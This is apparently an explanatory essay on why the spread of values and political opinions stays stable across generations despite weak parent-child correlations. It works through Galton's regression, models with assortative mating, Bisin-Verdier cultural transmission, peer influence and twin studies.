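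The former students' later answers suggest a minimum for reliability. Jennings and colleagues measured how well the students' answers in 1982, at about 35, predicted their answers in 1997, at about 50. Both random error and real changes of mind lower the resulting coefficient, so reliability should be at least that high, unless opinions had become more spread out in the meantime. Dividing the parent-child correlation by this minimum gives a rough upper limit for the corrected correlation, assuming the parents answered in 1965 about as reliably as their children did in middle age.

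The researchers reported separate 1982 to 1997 coefficients for people who had agreed with their parent in 1965 and people who had not. The table uses whichever was lower, to make the upper limit as high as possible.

| Measure | Parent-child coefficient, 1965 | Former students' answers, 1982 to 1997 | Rough upper limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party loyalty | .56 | .67 | .84 |
| School integration | .35 | .41 | .85 |
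| Prayer in schools | .35 | .56 | .63 |
| Trust in government | .18 | .30 | .60 |
| Interest in politics | .11 | .38 | .29 |
| Tolerance of nonconformists | .13 | .48 | .27 |
| Big business compared with labor unions | .07 | .44 | .16 |

Random error could be hiding a strong family resemblance in views on school integration. Consistent with this, Jennings and colleagues found that the parent-child correlation for racial attitudes rose to the level of those for party and religion once they corrected for error. Parents may therefore have contributed more to the similar averages on race than the raw correlations suggest.

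For trust in government, dividing the parent-child links of .02 in 1973 and .03 in 1982 by .30 gives an upper limit of .10. That limit is probably much too high, because the .30 is low partly due to the real fall in trust over these decades.

The contrast remains strongest for ratings of business and labor. Even the most generous correction raises the parent-child correlation to only .16, yet the two generations' average ratings of both groups were almost identical. The correlation for tolerance of nonconformists also stays low after correction, although the generations' averages were further apart.

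For personal values, correcting for what most Swiss people have in common widens the contrast. After Döring and colleagues made this correction, very little similarity specific to the family remained, while the average profiles of children and adults still matched almost exactly. Without the correction, the raw profile similarity of .53 could suggest that Swiss families pass on their values fairly faithfully and that this keeps society stable.

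Unreliable answers probably account for much of the contrast on race, some of it on school prayer, and little of it on business and labor. Even a corrected correlation of .60 would leave nearly two-thirds of the variance in children's opinions unrelated to their parents' answers.

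## How can a population keep its shape when children differ from their parents?

In February 1877 the English scientist Francis Galton asked much the same question, about bodies rather than opinions, in a talk at the Royal Institution in London. Very tall people rarely have children as tall as themselves, yet each generation has about the same number of tall, medium and short people per thousand. Galton thought most people saw no puzzle here because they assumed that like produces like.

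Galton answered with an extreme case, comparing 100 giants with 100 men of medium height. The giants marry less often and have fewer children, and those children are on average shorter than their fathers. Giants therefore have too few giant children to replace themselves. Since the next generation has about as many giants as before, most of them must come from more ordinary families. Nine years later, Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) confirmed with real measurements that exceptional men more often had fairly ordinary parents than exceptional ones.

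The opposite problem arises if children scatter around their parents' position. Some children of extreme parents will then be even more extreme, and the population should spread out further with every generation. A stable population therefore needs both a source of new extreme members and something that stops the spread from growing.

### The sweet peas

Galton looked for an answer in sweet peas, which don't cross-fertilise, so each seed has a single parent. He made up sets of seven packets. Each packet held ten seeds of exactly the same weight, and the weight varied between packets from very small to giant. Friends from Nairn in northern Scotland to Cornwall in south-west England each planted a set and sent back the harvest. Two plantings failed, but he got more or less complete harvests from seven sets, grown from 490 seeds.

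The 1886 paper gives the average sizes, in hundredths of an inch.

| Diameter of parent seed | Average diameter of offspring |
|---|---|
| 21 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.3 |
| 19 | 16.0 |
| 18 | 16.3 |
| 17 | 15.6 |
| 16 | 16.0 |
| 15 | 15.3 |

The parents' diameters span 6 units, while the offspring's averages span only about 2. After smoothing the figures, Galton concluded that a difference of one unit between two parent seeds shrank to about a third of a unit between their offspring. He first called this movement back towards the middle "reversion" and later "regression".

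Seeds from the same packet produced offspring of many sizes, which the averages don't show. Galton called this variation "family variability". He was astonished to find that it was as large among the offspring of small seeds as among those of big ones, and he admitted that he couldn't have solved the problem if it had not been.

Regression toward the middle and variation within families can balance exactly. Suppose the seeds in a population have a standard deviation of 10, and regression leaves each family's average four-fifths as far from the middle as its parent was, so the family averages have a standard deviation of 8. If the seeds within each family vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6, the whole new generation has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²), which is 10 again.

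If the spread of a population is disturbed, it also moves back toward its stable value. The descendants of a single medium-sized seed would have a standard deviation of 6 in the first generation, then 7.7, 8.6 and 9.1, approaching 10. A population that started at 20 would fall to 17.1, then 14.9, and also approach 10. Regression removes a fixed proportion of each deviation, so it removes more when the population is widely spread. Galton compared it to a spring with a weight on it, which stretches until its pull equals the weight.

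### Is regression a cause or a by-product?

Many historians credit Galton with discovering that regression needs no biological cause. Stigler (2010), in *Darwin, Galton and the Statistical Enlightenment*, treats the 1877 lecture as a failed attempt and dates the breakthrough to Galton's address in Aberdeen on 10 September 1885. By then Galton had collected the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples by offering prizes for family records. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's. On average, the children's heights differed from the general average of 68¼ inches by two-thirds as much as their parents' average height did.

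Regression also happens in reverse, from children to parents. *Statistic Notes*, a short explanation of regression for medical readers, reports that when the parents' average height was between 70 and 71 inches, the children averaged 69.5. When the children were between 70 and 71 inches, their parents averaged 69.0. Children can't pass their height back to their parents, so the note calls regression "a statistical, not a genetic phenomenon". It appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated.

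Krashniak and Lamm (2021), in *Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types*, argue that Galton never gave up the idea that a hereditary process made offspring revert. In their account, the biometricians, a group of researchers who measured inherited traits, introduced the purely statistical explanation of regression during a dispute over evolution in the early 1900s and then credited it to Galton.

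The 1886 paper gives some support to this view. Galton explained regression by saying that children inherit partly from their parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who on average resemble the general population. He likened the result to wine diluted with water. He also proposed to measure the "stability of a type" by how strongly offspring regress towards it, which would be an odd measure if regression were only a by-product of imperfect correlation. According to Krashniak and Lamm, he used the idea to argue that some types resist evolutionary change.

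Regression to the mean may not be enough to explain a stable population. Stigler argued in a 2016 book that it removes the apparent conflict between variation among offspring and a constant spread in the population, without any need for a cause. Krashniak and Lamm, in *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem*, find this argument problematic.

Statistical regression can occur even in a population whose spread keeps growing, as a small change to the seed example shows. Suppose there is no pull towards the middle, so that each family's average equals its parent's size, and family variability is still 6. The population's standard deviation rises from 10 to 11.7 in one generation and continues to grow. A parent 10 units above average was one standard deviation above it. Its offspring are also 10 units above average, on average, but that is only 0.86 of the new, larger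 standard deviation. With a single parent, a stable spread requires a process that brings children's actual positions closer to the middle, for opinions as well as for peas.

### A model with two parents

A child's position on some value can be written as

child = A + b × (parents' average - A) + new variation

A is a fixed anchor towards which children's values regress. b is the share of the parents' distance from the anchor that their child keeps, on average. New variation is everything else that makes children of similar parents differ. In survey data, it includes random error in their answers.

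On a 100-point scale with the anchor at 50 and b = 0.6, a mother at 80 and a father at 70 have an average of 75, which is 25 points above the anchor. Their children will on average be 15 points above it (0.6 × 25), at 65, with some higher and some lower.

To see what happens to the whole population, start with adults whose standard deviation is 20, so that their variance is 400. Averaging two parents narrows the spread, because an extreme person often has a less extreme partner. If the correlation between partners is m, the variance of the couples' averages is (1 + m)/2 times the variance of individuals. With m = 0.4, that leaves 70 percent. Multiplying every distance by 0.6 then multiplies the variance by 0.36. The full equation is

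next generation's variance = b² × (1 + m)/2 × old variance + variance of the new variation

Here 0.36 × 0.7 is about 0.25, so a quarter of the old variance, about 101 of the 400, comes through the parents. To keep the standard deviation at 20, new variation has to supply the other 299, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17.

Without new variation, the standard deviation would fall from 20 to 10, then to 5 and 2.5, and the population would be close to unanimous within a few generations. In this model, a society keeps its range of opinion only because children depart from what their parents' positions would predict. New variation also restores that range after a shock. If some event halved the standard deviation to 10 and the new variation stayed the same, the standard deviation would be 18 in the next generation and 19.5 in the one after that.

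Galton's equation for height is the special case in which partners are no more alike than by chance. He wrote v²p²/2 + f² = p², where v is the two-thirds regression, p is the variability of the population and f is the variability among children of similar parents. He measured variability by the distance from the average within which half of a group falls, and found 1.7 inches for p and 1.5 for f. The left side comes to 0.64 + 2.25 = 2.89, which is 1.7². He had estimated all three numbers separately, so the agreement was a test of the equation, though he warned that his measurements were rough.

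The model also predicts parent-child similarity. Once the spread is steady, the correlation between a child and one of its parents is

correlation with one parent = b × (1 + m)/2

With b = 0.6 and m = 0.4, the parent-child correlation is .42, within the range that Jennings and Niemi found for different political questions. The same process can therefore produce both a modest correlation and an unchanging distribution.

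But opinions may not blend the way heights do. A child with a Democratic mother and a Republican father may join one party rather than end up halfway between them. Even with heights, Galton noticed that when parents differed by five inches or more, their children showed a faint tendency to fall into two sets, one taking after each parent. If every child copied one parent, chosen by a coin toss, the distribution would stay the same apart from chance, with no anchor. The correlation with either parent would still be only .50 if partners were matched at random. Such copying could explain some of the moderate correlations for party, but it can't explain a correlation of .12 unless partners tend to be opposites or careless answers hide most of the resemblance.

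### Partners who resemble each other

Galton checked whether tall people married tall people by sorting husbands and wives into tall, medium and short. He counted 27 couples in which both were tall or both short, and 32 in which one was tall and the other short. The entries for these mixed couples in his table add up to 26 rather than 32, but with either count he could treat the couples as if they had paired by chance.

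Partners resemble each other more in their political and religious values than in most personality traits. *Evidence of correlations between human partners based on systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2023) combines 480 correlations from 199 studies. Of the 22 traits it covers, political values have the highest average correlation between partners, at .58, and extraversion has the lowest, at .08. Religious attitudes are also near the top. The .58 is an average over many places and measures, and the correlations varied a good deal between samples. A later review, *Personality Genomics*, likewise describes assortative mating (partners resembling each other more than chance would produce) as especially strong for political preferences and religiosity and slight for most personality traits.

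The table shows what assortative mating does in the model when b is 0.6 and the new variation stays at the level used above.

| Correlation between partners (m) | Share of variance that comes through parents | Correlation between child and one parent | Standard deviation once stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | .30 | 19.1 |
| .2 | 22% | .36 | 19.5 |
| .4 | 25% | .42 | 20.0 |
| .6 | 29% | .48 | 20.5 |

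When partners are more alike, fewer couples cancel out each other's extremes, so the population spreads out a little more. The parent-child correlation rises much more, because a child who takes after its mother will also resemble its father. The population's average doesn't change.

Party loyalty is a rough real-world example, with a parent-child correlation of .59 in 1965. If husbands and wives correlated at about .58 at the time, b was roughly 0.75, and about 44 percent of the variance came through the parents. With the same b and randomly matched couples, the parent-child correlation would have been only .37. Much of the apparent strength of party inheritance may therefore come from parents agreeing with each other.

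This also makes a single correlation hard to interpret. A correlation of .42 could mean that b is 0.6 and partners correlate at .4, or that b is 0.84 and partners don't correlate at all. Researchers who interview only one parent per family can't tell these cases apart.

Partners may be alike for several reasons. Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, studied 118 traits in 51,664 British couples, using genetic differences to help distinguish causes from coincidence. They found evidence that people choose partners like themselves on 64 traits. On 40 of those traits, partners were more alike than this choice could explain, which suggests that shared circumstances also contribute. Household income accounted for about 30 percent of the correlations between partners.

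The reason parents agree makes little difference in the model, as long as they already agree while raising their children. If couples grow more alike only after that, a survey of older couples will overestimate m.

### The anchor

So far the population's average has stayed at the anchor. An average that starts elsewhere moves towards the anchor, and the gap shrinks by a fraction 1 - b each generation. With b = 0.6, an average 10 points above the anchor will be 6 points above it among the children and 3.6 among the grandchildren.

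Galton's peas seem to have been in this position. Their offspring regressed towards a diameter of 15.5, well below the average of the seeds he had bought from a nursery. Seeds from his middle packet, at 18, produced offspring averaging 16.3. He had some reason to think that self-sown plants produced seeds of about 15.5. If he had planted the whole bag, the average seed size would have fallen. Galton also allowed in his 1877 lecture that offspring might revert towards something other than the population average.

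The population's average also follows the anchor when it moves. The table shows how far the average has moved after a single, permanent 10-point shift in the anchor.

| Parental influence (b) | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Where parents have little influence, a population returns quickly to a fixed anchor and moves just as quickly when the anchor moves, so its stability depends almost entirely on the anchor staying put. Strong parental influence slows both movements but can't stop a steady drift. If the anchor moves by the same amount in every generation, the population eventually moves at the same speed. It lags the anchor by a quarter of a generation when b is 0.2, one and a half generations when b is 0.6, and nine generations when b is 0.9.

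In the 1965 interviews, parents' and students' ratings of big business correlated at .12, which implies a b between 0.12 and 0.24 unless the two parents tended to disagree with each other. Parents would then account for at most 3 percent of the variance in students' ratings, and almost all of the spread would be new in each generation. Since the two generations' averages were almost identical, the anchor must have been close to the parents' average.

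Trust in government shows the other side of weak parental influence, because the average fell sharply once conditions changed.

For values, the anchor stands for influences from outside a child's family, such as schools, news and friends, though the model itself doesn't specify this. The anchor can also move. If children regress towards the average opinion of the adults around them, the anchor is the previous generation's average. The population then stays wherever it is, and nothing brings it back after an accidental shift.

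Family size can also keep a population's average away from its anchor. Suppose people with high scores on some value have more children, so that the average parent, counted once for each child, scores 2 points above the average adult. With b = 0.2, the population settles half a point above the anchor. With b = 0.6 it settles 3 points above, and with b = 0.9, after many generations, 18 points above. Large families change a society's values much more when parents strongly influence their children.

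Real families also differ in b, which the model holds constant, since highly political parents pass on their party loyalty more reliably than others. If such parents also hold the more extreme positions, those positions will fade more slowly than they would under a single b.

### Party loyalty in 1965

For a choice between parties, a transition table serves the same purpose as the equation. For each position a parent may hold, it gives the share of children who end up at each position. Jennings and Niemi published one for the 1965 families, in percent, counting people who only leaned towards a party as Independents.

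| Parent | Student is a Democrat | Student is an Independent | Student is a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 65.9 | 26.8 | 7.3 |
| Independent | 29.4 | 53.2 | 17.2 |
| Republican | 12.7 | 36.5 | 50.8 |

Forty-one percent of students were in a different category from their parent, but most of these differences cancelled out across the population. Moving 12 percent of the parents to other categories would have been enough to match the students' overall distribution.

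Movement between the two parties almost completely cancelled out. Children of Republicans were nearly twice as likely to become Democrats as children of Democrats were to become Republicans, but there were also nearly twice as many Democratic parents, so each group of converts made up about 3.5 percent of all students. Jennings and Niemi pointed out that the Democrats kept more of their own children and also won more children of Independents, and attributed this to influences outside the family, perhaps including the Democratic majorities of the time.

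Repeating the same table shows where these rates would lead if they never changed.

| | Democrat | Independent | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 1965 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| Students, 1965 | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Students' children, at the same rates | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| Long run, at the same rates | 41% | 39% | 20% |

Most of the change happens in the first generation, and after that the distribution barely moves. The long-run distribution, which serves as the anchor here, depends only on the rates in the transition table and not on the starting point. A country in which everyone began as a Republican would be 37 percent Democratic, 40 percent Independent and 23 percent Republican after four generations, and would end up at the same 41, 39 and 20.

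This is an illustration, not a forecast. The table compares 18-year-olds with middle-aged adults, and Jennings and Niemi suggested that the students had weaker party ties partly because they lacked their parents' long experience of voting. If many of them later settled on a party, the table overstates the drift towards Independents. The calculation also assumes that all kinds of families have the same number of children and that grandparents have no influence of their own. Above all, it holds the rates fixed, but a war, a popular president or a new issue could change them within a few years.

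Even if the rates did stay fixed, children would not become more like their parents as the population settled. Once the shares reached 41, 39 and 20 percent, about 42 percent of each new generation would still belong to a different category from their parent, slightly more than in 1965. In each generation, Democrats would lose about 14 percent of the population to the other two groups and gain the same share from them.

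## What do teachers, peers and the wider society contribute?

A fixed anchor can hold a population's average in place, but it treats all influences on a child from outside the family as one, even though they don't all affect a population in the same way. Teachers can pass the older generation's values to children from many families, while friends of the same age can spread a value that few of their elders hold.

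### Three channels

*Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1981) classifies the ways people pass on culture and develops a mathematical theory of their effects. Vertical transmission runs from parents to their children. Oblique transmission runs from other adults of the parents' generation, such as teachers or clergy, to children. Horizontal transmission runs between people of the same generation. For example, a girl may become religious because her mother is, because a priest impressed her, or because her friends joined a youth group.

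Researchers still use these terms. In *When to retire*, Goto and Plotkin (2026) cite studies in which oblique teaching accounts for much of what people learn after early childhood. They add that modern societies have made such teaching a full-time job. Much of their evidence concerns skills such as hunting, but children may learn values from different people.

*Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission* (Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues, 1982) surveyed Stanford University students and their parents about a variety of traits to find out which channel matters for which trait. It concluded that the family mostly determined religion and politics. This fits the American interviews of 1965, where party loyalty had one of the strongest parent-child correlations. However, Stanford students are hardly typical of young Americans, and parents and children can also resemble each other because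 they share genes or a neighbourhood.

Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues also argued that a trait's stability depends on the channel that transmits it, and that transmission within the family conserves traits well. Strong parental influence does slow a population's response to outside pressure, but a simple model shows that it doesn't always keep the population's mix of values the same.

### Copying a parent or a random adult

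*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) combines the vertical and oblique channels in one model. Their 2025 survey, *Economic Models of Cultural Transmission*, still treats that model as the standard framework.

Everyone in the model holds one of two values, A or B, and every family has one parent and one child. With probability d, the child takes its parent's value. Otherwise the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population, who may happen to hold the parent's value too. If q is the share of adults who hold A, then

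chance that the child of an A parent holds A = d + (1 - d) × q

Suppose 70 percent of adults hold A and d is 0.2. Of the children with A parents, 20 percent take the value directly from their parents. The other 80 percent copy a random adult, who has a 70 percent chance of holding A, which adds another 56 percent. So 76 percent of these children hold A. Of the children with B parents, 44 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) hold B and the other 56 percent hold A.

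The next generation is still split 70 to 30. The A families supply 0.7 × 76, or 53.2 percentage points of A holders, and the B families supply 0.3 × 56, or 16.8 points, for a total of 70. The children who follow their parents are split 70 to 30 because their parents are, and the children who copy random adults are split the same way because they copy from the same generation. Combining the two groups in any proportion therefore gives the same split.

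The parent-child correlation, by contrast, depends only on d. Having an A parent rather than a B parent raises a child's chance of holding A from 56 to 76 percent, a difference of 0.20. Since the two generations have the same split, this difference equals the correlation.

| Probability of taking the parent's value (d) | A families whose child holds A | B families whose child holds B | All children who differ from their parent | Parent-child correlation | Split in the next generation |
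|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 42% | 0 | 70/30 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 44% | 34% | .20 | 70/30 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 65% | 21% | .50 | 70/30 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 86% | 8% | .80 | 70/30 |

Separate surveys of each generation would give the same result in all four rows. When d is 0.2, 76 percent of children with A parents agree with their parents, but 70 percent would agree without any parental influence.

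The 1965 transition table for party loyalty allows a rough check. The formula gives a d of about 0.33 for Democrats, 0.38 for Independents and 0.33 for Republicans, so a single value of d nearly explains why Democrats kept so many more of their children than Republicans did.

The model is much worse at predicting which affiliation the other children adopted. If they had copied random adults, about 16 percent of both Democrats' and Republicans' children would have become Independents. The actual figures were 27 percent for Democrats' children and 37 percent for Republicans' children. Far fewer joined the opposite party than the model predicts. Many students had evidently moved towards a position more common among people their own age than among their parents' generation.

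### When one group passes on its value better

The split stays the same only if d is equal in both groups. Call the probabilities d1 for A families and d2 for B families. In each generation, A loses the children of A parents who copy a B adult, a share of q(1 - d1)(1 - q). It gains the children of B parents who copy an A adult, a share of (1 - q)(1 - d2)q. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

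change in A's share = q(1 - q)(d1 - d2)

With A at 70 percent, d1 at 0.3 and d2 at 0.2, the change is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.1 percentage points. A would reach 87 percent after ten generations and eventually take over completely.

d1 and d2 affect A's gain only through their difference. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, A would gain the same 2.1 points, although the parent-child correlation would be above .8 instead of below .25. A society in which nearly all children take after their parents can therefore change as fast as one in which few do. This is an exception to the claim that transmission within the family conserves a trait.

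Real minorities often survive for centuries. Bisin and Verdier explain this by letting parents decide how much effort to put into passing on their value. If a group makes up 90 percent of the population and its parents make no effort, their children will still adopt its value nine times out of ten. Raising d from 0 to 0.2 adds only 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up 10 percent, the same effort adds 18 points. Minority parents therefore have more reason to spend time on religious lessons, choose a like-minded school or live near families like their own.

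Parents also try harder the more they mind a child holding the other value. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, call this "cultural intolerance". If the cost of effort rises with its square, each group's d equals its intolerance multiplied by the share of the population outside the group. The table gives the results for an intolerance of 0.6 among A parents and 0.4 among B parents.

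| Share holding A | d in A families | d in B families | Share holding A in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 87.3% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 36.3% |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 14.5% |

As long as both groups exist at the start, A's share of the population moves towards 60 percent. In general, the resting point is A's intolerance divided by the sum of the two groups' intolerances. At 60 percent, the two groups try equally hard and the parent-child correlation is .24. So parents can keep a population diverse even though their children resemble them only weakly.

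Bisin and Verdier also show that parents put more effort into this contest than is good for them as a whole. At 60 percent, the two groups' efforts cancel out, so the split would stay the same if neither group tried.

Whether diversity lasts depends on what parents want. Bisin and Verdier assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by the parents' own preferences. In a shorter paper the same year in *Economics Letters*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) found that diversity disappears over time if parents judge by the child's preferences instead. Diversity would also disappear if parents tried harder to pass on their value when it was already popular, perhaps because a lone family sees no point in resisting the majority.

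When there are more than two values, some groups may die out. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2009), in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions*, found a single stable mix that always contains at least two groups, with less tolerant groups more likely to survive. The more the groups differ in tolerance, the fewer survive. Bisin and Verdier describe a version by Wu and Zhang with a left, a centre and a right. If people at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre, the moderates die out, because parents at the extremes have more to fear from the wider society and so try harder to pass on their values.

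The 1965 party figures offer little support for the idea that parents in the minority try harder, since d was about the same for Republicans as for Democrats, who were nearly twice as numerous. But parties may be a poor test, because an American parent in 1965 could probably tolerate a child voting for the other party more easily than a devout parent could tolerate a child leaving the faith.

### Stable until something disturbs it

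When d is fixed and equal, the population stays at 70 to 30 only because nothing pushes it elsewhere. If a war or a scandal leaves adults split 60 to 40, the next generation will copy them and also be split 60 to 40, as will the one after it. A fixed anchor at 70 percent would instead gradually pull the share back.

Two societies can therefore look equally stable in surveys taken over quiet decades but respond quite differently to a shock.

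Minority effort restores the old split because it pulls the population towards a resting point, but that point depends on how intolerant each group is. If A parents came to mind having B children only as much as B parents mind having A children, the resting point would move from 60 to 50 percent.

Chance also matters when the population has no anchor. If a million children each copy a different random adult, chance moves the overall split by a small fraction of a percentage point. But suppose the children who look outside the family all choose among the same ten adults, such as popular preachers or broadcasters, and these ten are a random sample of the population. The share of the ten who hold A would typically differ from 70 percent by about 14 points. With d at 0.2, the share in the whole new generation would differ from 70 percent by nearly 12 points, and nothing would correct the error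 later.

Bisin and Verdier note that, for values people hold by degree, if each child blended a parent's position with society's average, everyone would eventually become alike unless something kept adding variation. Nakamura (2021), in *Conjugate Distribution Laws in Cultural Evolution via Statistical Learning*, suggests that ordinary mistakes in learning can add that variation.

His main example is music. A composer who uses a certain interval 30 percent of the time will use it about 30 times in a piece with 100 intervals, but could easily use it 26 or 34 times. A learner who studies the piece adopts its proportion, writes a new piece, and passes on a slightly different proportion to the next learner.

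If copying is purely vertical, with every learner studying only one predecessor, these errors build up until each line of learners uses the interval either always or never. The population's average is still 30 percent, but the original distribution is lost, because 30 percent of learners now always use the interval and the other 70 percent never do.

The distribution settles down if learners also give some weight to the average of the older generation. In Nakamura's model it approaches a shape that statisticians call a beta distribution, whose variance is

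average × (1 - average) ÷ (2 × sample size × outside weight + 1)

With an average of 0.3, samples of 100 and an outside weight of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.14. Doubling the outside weight reduces it to 0.10. Even at the lower weight, the pull toward the average stops the drift to the extremes, while learners still correlate with their main predecessor at about .95. The distribution can therefore be stable even when learners copy their main predecessor very closely, provided that they take a little from elsewhere.

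Nakamura compared the prediction with 77 distributions of musical features from classical music, Irish folk songs, Japanese pop, and Western popular songs and jazz. The beta distribution fitted better than two common alternatives, but only 14 percent of the distributions were statistically consistent with it. That is modest support even for music, and the study didn't examine moral or political values. The model can explain why the spread stays the same, but not why the average would return after a shock, because the outside influence is the population's own current average rather than a fixed value.

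### Friends of the same age

Horizontal transmission can weaken the resemblance between parents and children without changing how common each value is in the population. If half of the children in the earlier 70/30 society, with d at 0.2, later drop their value and copy a random person of their own age, the split stays 70 to 30, but the parent-child correlation falls from .20 to .10.

This requires children to copy their peers without favouring any value. If each child instead asks three random peers and adopts the majority's answer, the share holding A rises from 70 to 78 percent after one round, 88 percent after two and 96 percent after three. Even a mild preference for the common view can remove a minority within one generation.

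Children may also learn from their peers a value that is rare among adults. This may be why so many of the students of 1965 were Independents, although their age may also explain it.

*Economics of cultural change* (2025) models a population with two traits, in which parents pass their trait to their children but people can switch under the influence of peers. Parents decide how open to make their children to people with the other trait. Depending on those choices, in the long run everyone adopts the same trait, both groups survive and mix, or both survive in isolation. Whether a minority trait disappears under peer influence therefore depends partly on whom parents let their children meet.

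### Choosing the surroundings

Parents choose a neighbourhood and often a school, which limits whom their children can befriend, so children rarely meet a random sample of society. Bisin and Verdier count choosing a like-minded neighbourhood and school among the ways parents raise d.

This makes d hard to interpret. Suppose parents pass on their value directly with a probability of 0.2. Of the children who instead look outside the family, 30 percent meet only people who hold the parent's value, and the rest meet a random sample. Then 83 percent of A children and 61 percent of B children keep their parent's value. The parent-child correlation is .44, more than twice the .2 that direct teaching alone would produce. The population is still split 70 to 30 between A and B, because both groups have sorted themselves to the same degree.

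A survey of parents and children would show only the .44, not that more than half of it came from neighbours, teachers and friends. It would also be hard to say whether the parents should get credit for that share, since they may have chosen the neighbourhood for its values or just for its rents.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, tested whether local attitudes, as well as parents' attitudes, affect children's attitudes. They used a large German household survey that asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to say how far they trust others. In earlier experiments, answers to these questions predicted how people behaved when real money was at stake.

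In a 2008 working paper, Dohmen and colleagues studied 3,751 children whose parents had both also answered the survey. The children were on average 25 years old, and about two-fifths lived apart from both parents. They resembled both parents in their attitudes to risk and trust, and the mother mattered especially for trust. Their attitudes were also related to the average attitude in their region, even after the researchers accounted for the parents' attitudes. Further checks indicated that this link did not arise from children moving to regions that suited them.

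That is good evidence that something outside the home matters, though it may not be other people's attitudes. A weak local economy, for example, could make everyone in a region more cautious even if they didn't influence each other. A single interview also measures parents' attitudes imperfectly, so the regional average may partly reflect what the interview missed about the parents.

### Genes

Parents also pass on genes, which affect temperament and perhaps values. Correlations between parents and children can't separate genetic influence from teaching, because either could make children resemble their parents.

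Twins help separate genetic from environmental influences, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up together. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11, along with 388 of their biological mothers and 249 biological fathers. They used verbal portraits to score parents and children on eight of Schwartz's values. The table shows the correlations for five of them.

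| Value | Identical twins | Fraternal twins of the same sex | Mothers and daughters | Fathers and sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring for people close to one) | .50 | .17 | .19 | -.02 |
| Achievement | .49 | .04 | .11 | .12 |
| Power | .41 | .18 | .14 | .19 |
| Self-direction | .38 | .19 | .13 | .23 |
| Security | .19 | .14 | .10 | .15 |

For most values, fraternal twins were much less alike than identical twins, and resembled each other about as much as children resembled their parents. If the home were the main reason for similarity, fraternal twins would be nearly as alike as identical ones.

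Kandler and colleagues fitted a model that separates the possible causes and allows for similarity between partners. In this model, genes accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in children's answers on self-direction. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so genes alone would produce a parent-child correlation of about .20. The observed correlations for self-direction ranged from .13 to .23.

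Averaged over the eight values, genetic differences accounted for 26 percent of the variance and the direct influence of parents' own values for about 1 percent. Other surroundings that the twins shared, possibly including friends, accounted for 7 percent. Experiences that the twins did not share, together with random error, accounted for 65 percent. Correcting for unreliable answers raised the genetic share to 37 percent and reduced the unshared part to 50 percent, while the parents' share stayed at about 1 percent. Security was an exception, with no detectable genetic influence.

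Parents may still influence their children's values in ways these figures don't show. Kandler and colleagues point out that two siblings may react differently to the same parent, in which case the model counts the parent's influence as unshared experience. A child's own dispositions may also shape how parents treat it, and the model can count the result as genetic. The model can't detect parents' influence on values that nearly all of them teach, such as putting kindness before power. The children were young, and the sample was small enough to miss modest effects.

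The German survey of risk and trust gives some reason to doubt a purely genetic explanation. Dohmen and colleagues report that first-born children resembled their parents more than later-born children did, although siblings inherit the same proportion of their parents' genes regardless of birth order. In the published article, they conclude that upbringing matters, because some features of parents and families strengthen the transmission of these attitudes. The two studies measured different attitudes at different ages, so both could be right.

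Genetic transmission could help keep the distribution of values in a population stable. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so siblings differ and every generation has new variation. The genes in a large population change little over a few decades, so their contribution to the average should stay nearly constant. For the same reason, genes can't explain a rapid change in a society's values, such as the collapse of Americans' trust in their government after 1965.

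### Are parents the right people to compare?

In *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018), the psychologist Liane Gabora rejects the terms "vertical" and "oblique" transmission. She argues that a mother and daughter are parent and child only biologically, and that their kinship makes no difference to how an idea spreads when the mother tells it to her daughter. Unlike a child, who has two biological parents, an idea can have any number of contributors. It can also pass through many "generations" in one conversation, one each time someone takes it up and restates it.

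Her objection is part of a larger argument that culture doesn't evolve by Darwinian selection. Organisms pass on genes, which contain instructions for building a new organism, and mostly don't pass on traits they acquire during their lives. She argues that culture has no such instructions and that people can pass on anything they have learned. *An Evolutionary Process Without Variation and Selection* (Gabora and Steel, 2021) develops a mathematical model of cultural change based on this argument.

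The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi replied in 2007 that viruses can't reproduce without a host either, and that early life probably evolved before DNA, so the missing instructions don't necessarily rule out a Darwinian account. Gabora answered that this evades the issue, because the standard mathematics of natural selection might not apply to viruses and early life either.

Researchers can use the three channels without settling that dispute. To ask whether children share their own parents' values, they have to identify the parents. "Vertical" is a convenient label for that relationship and needn't imply that ideas travel like genes. Modellers can also define a parent by influence instead of birth. Nakamura gives every learner a main "cultural parent", who could be a teacher or a favourite composer, and the mathematics works the same way.

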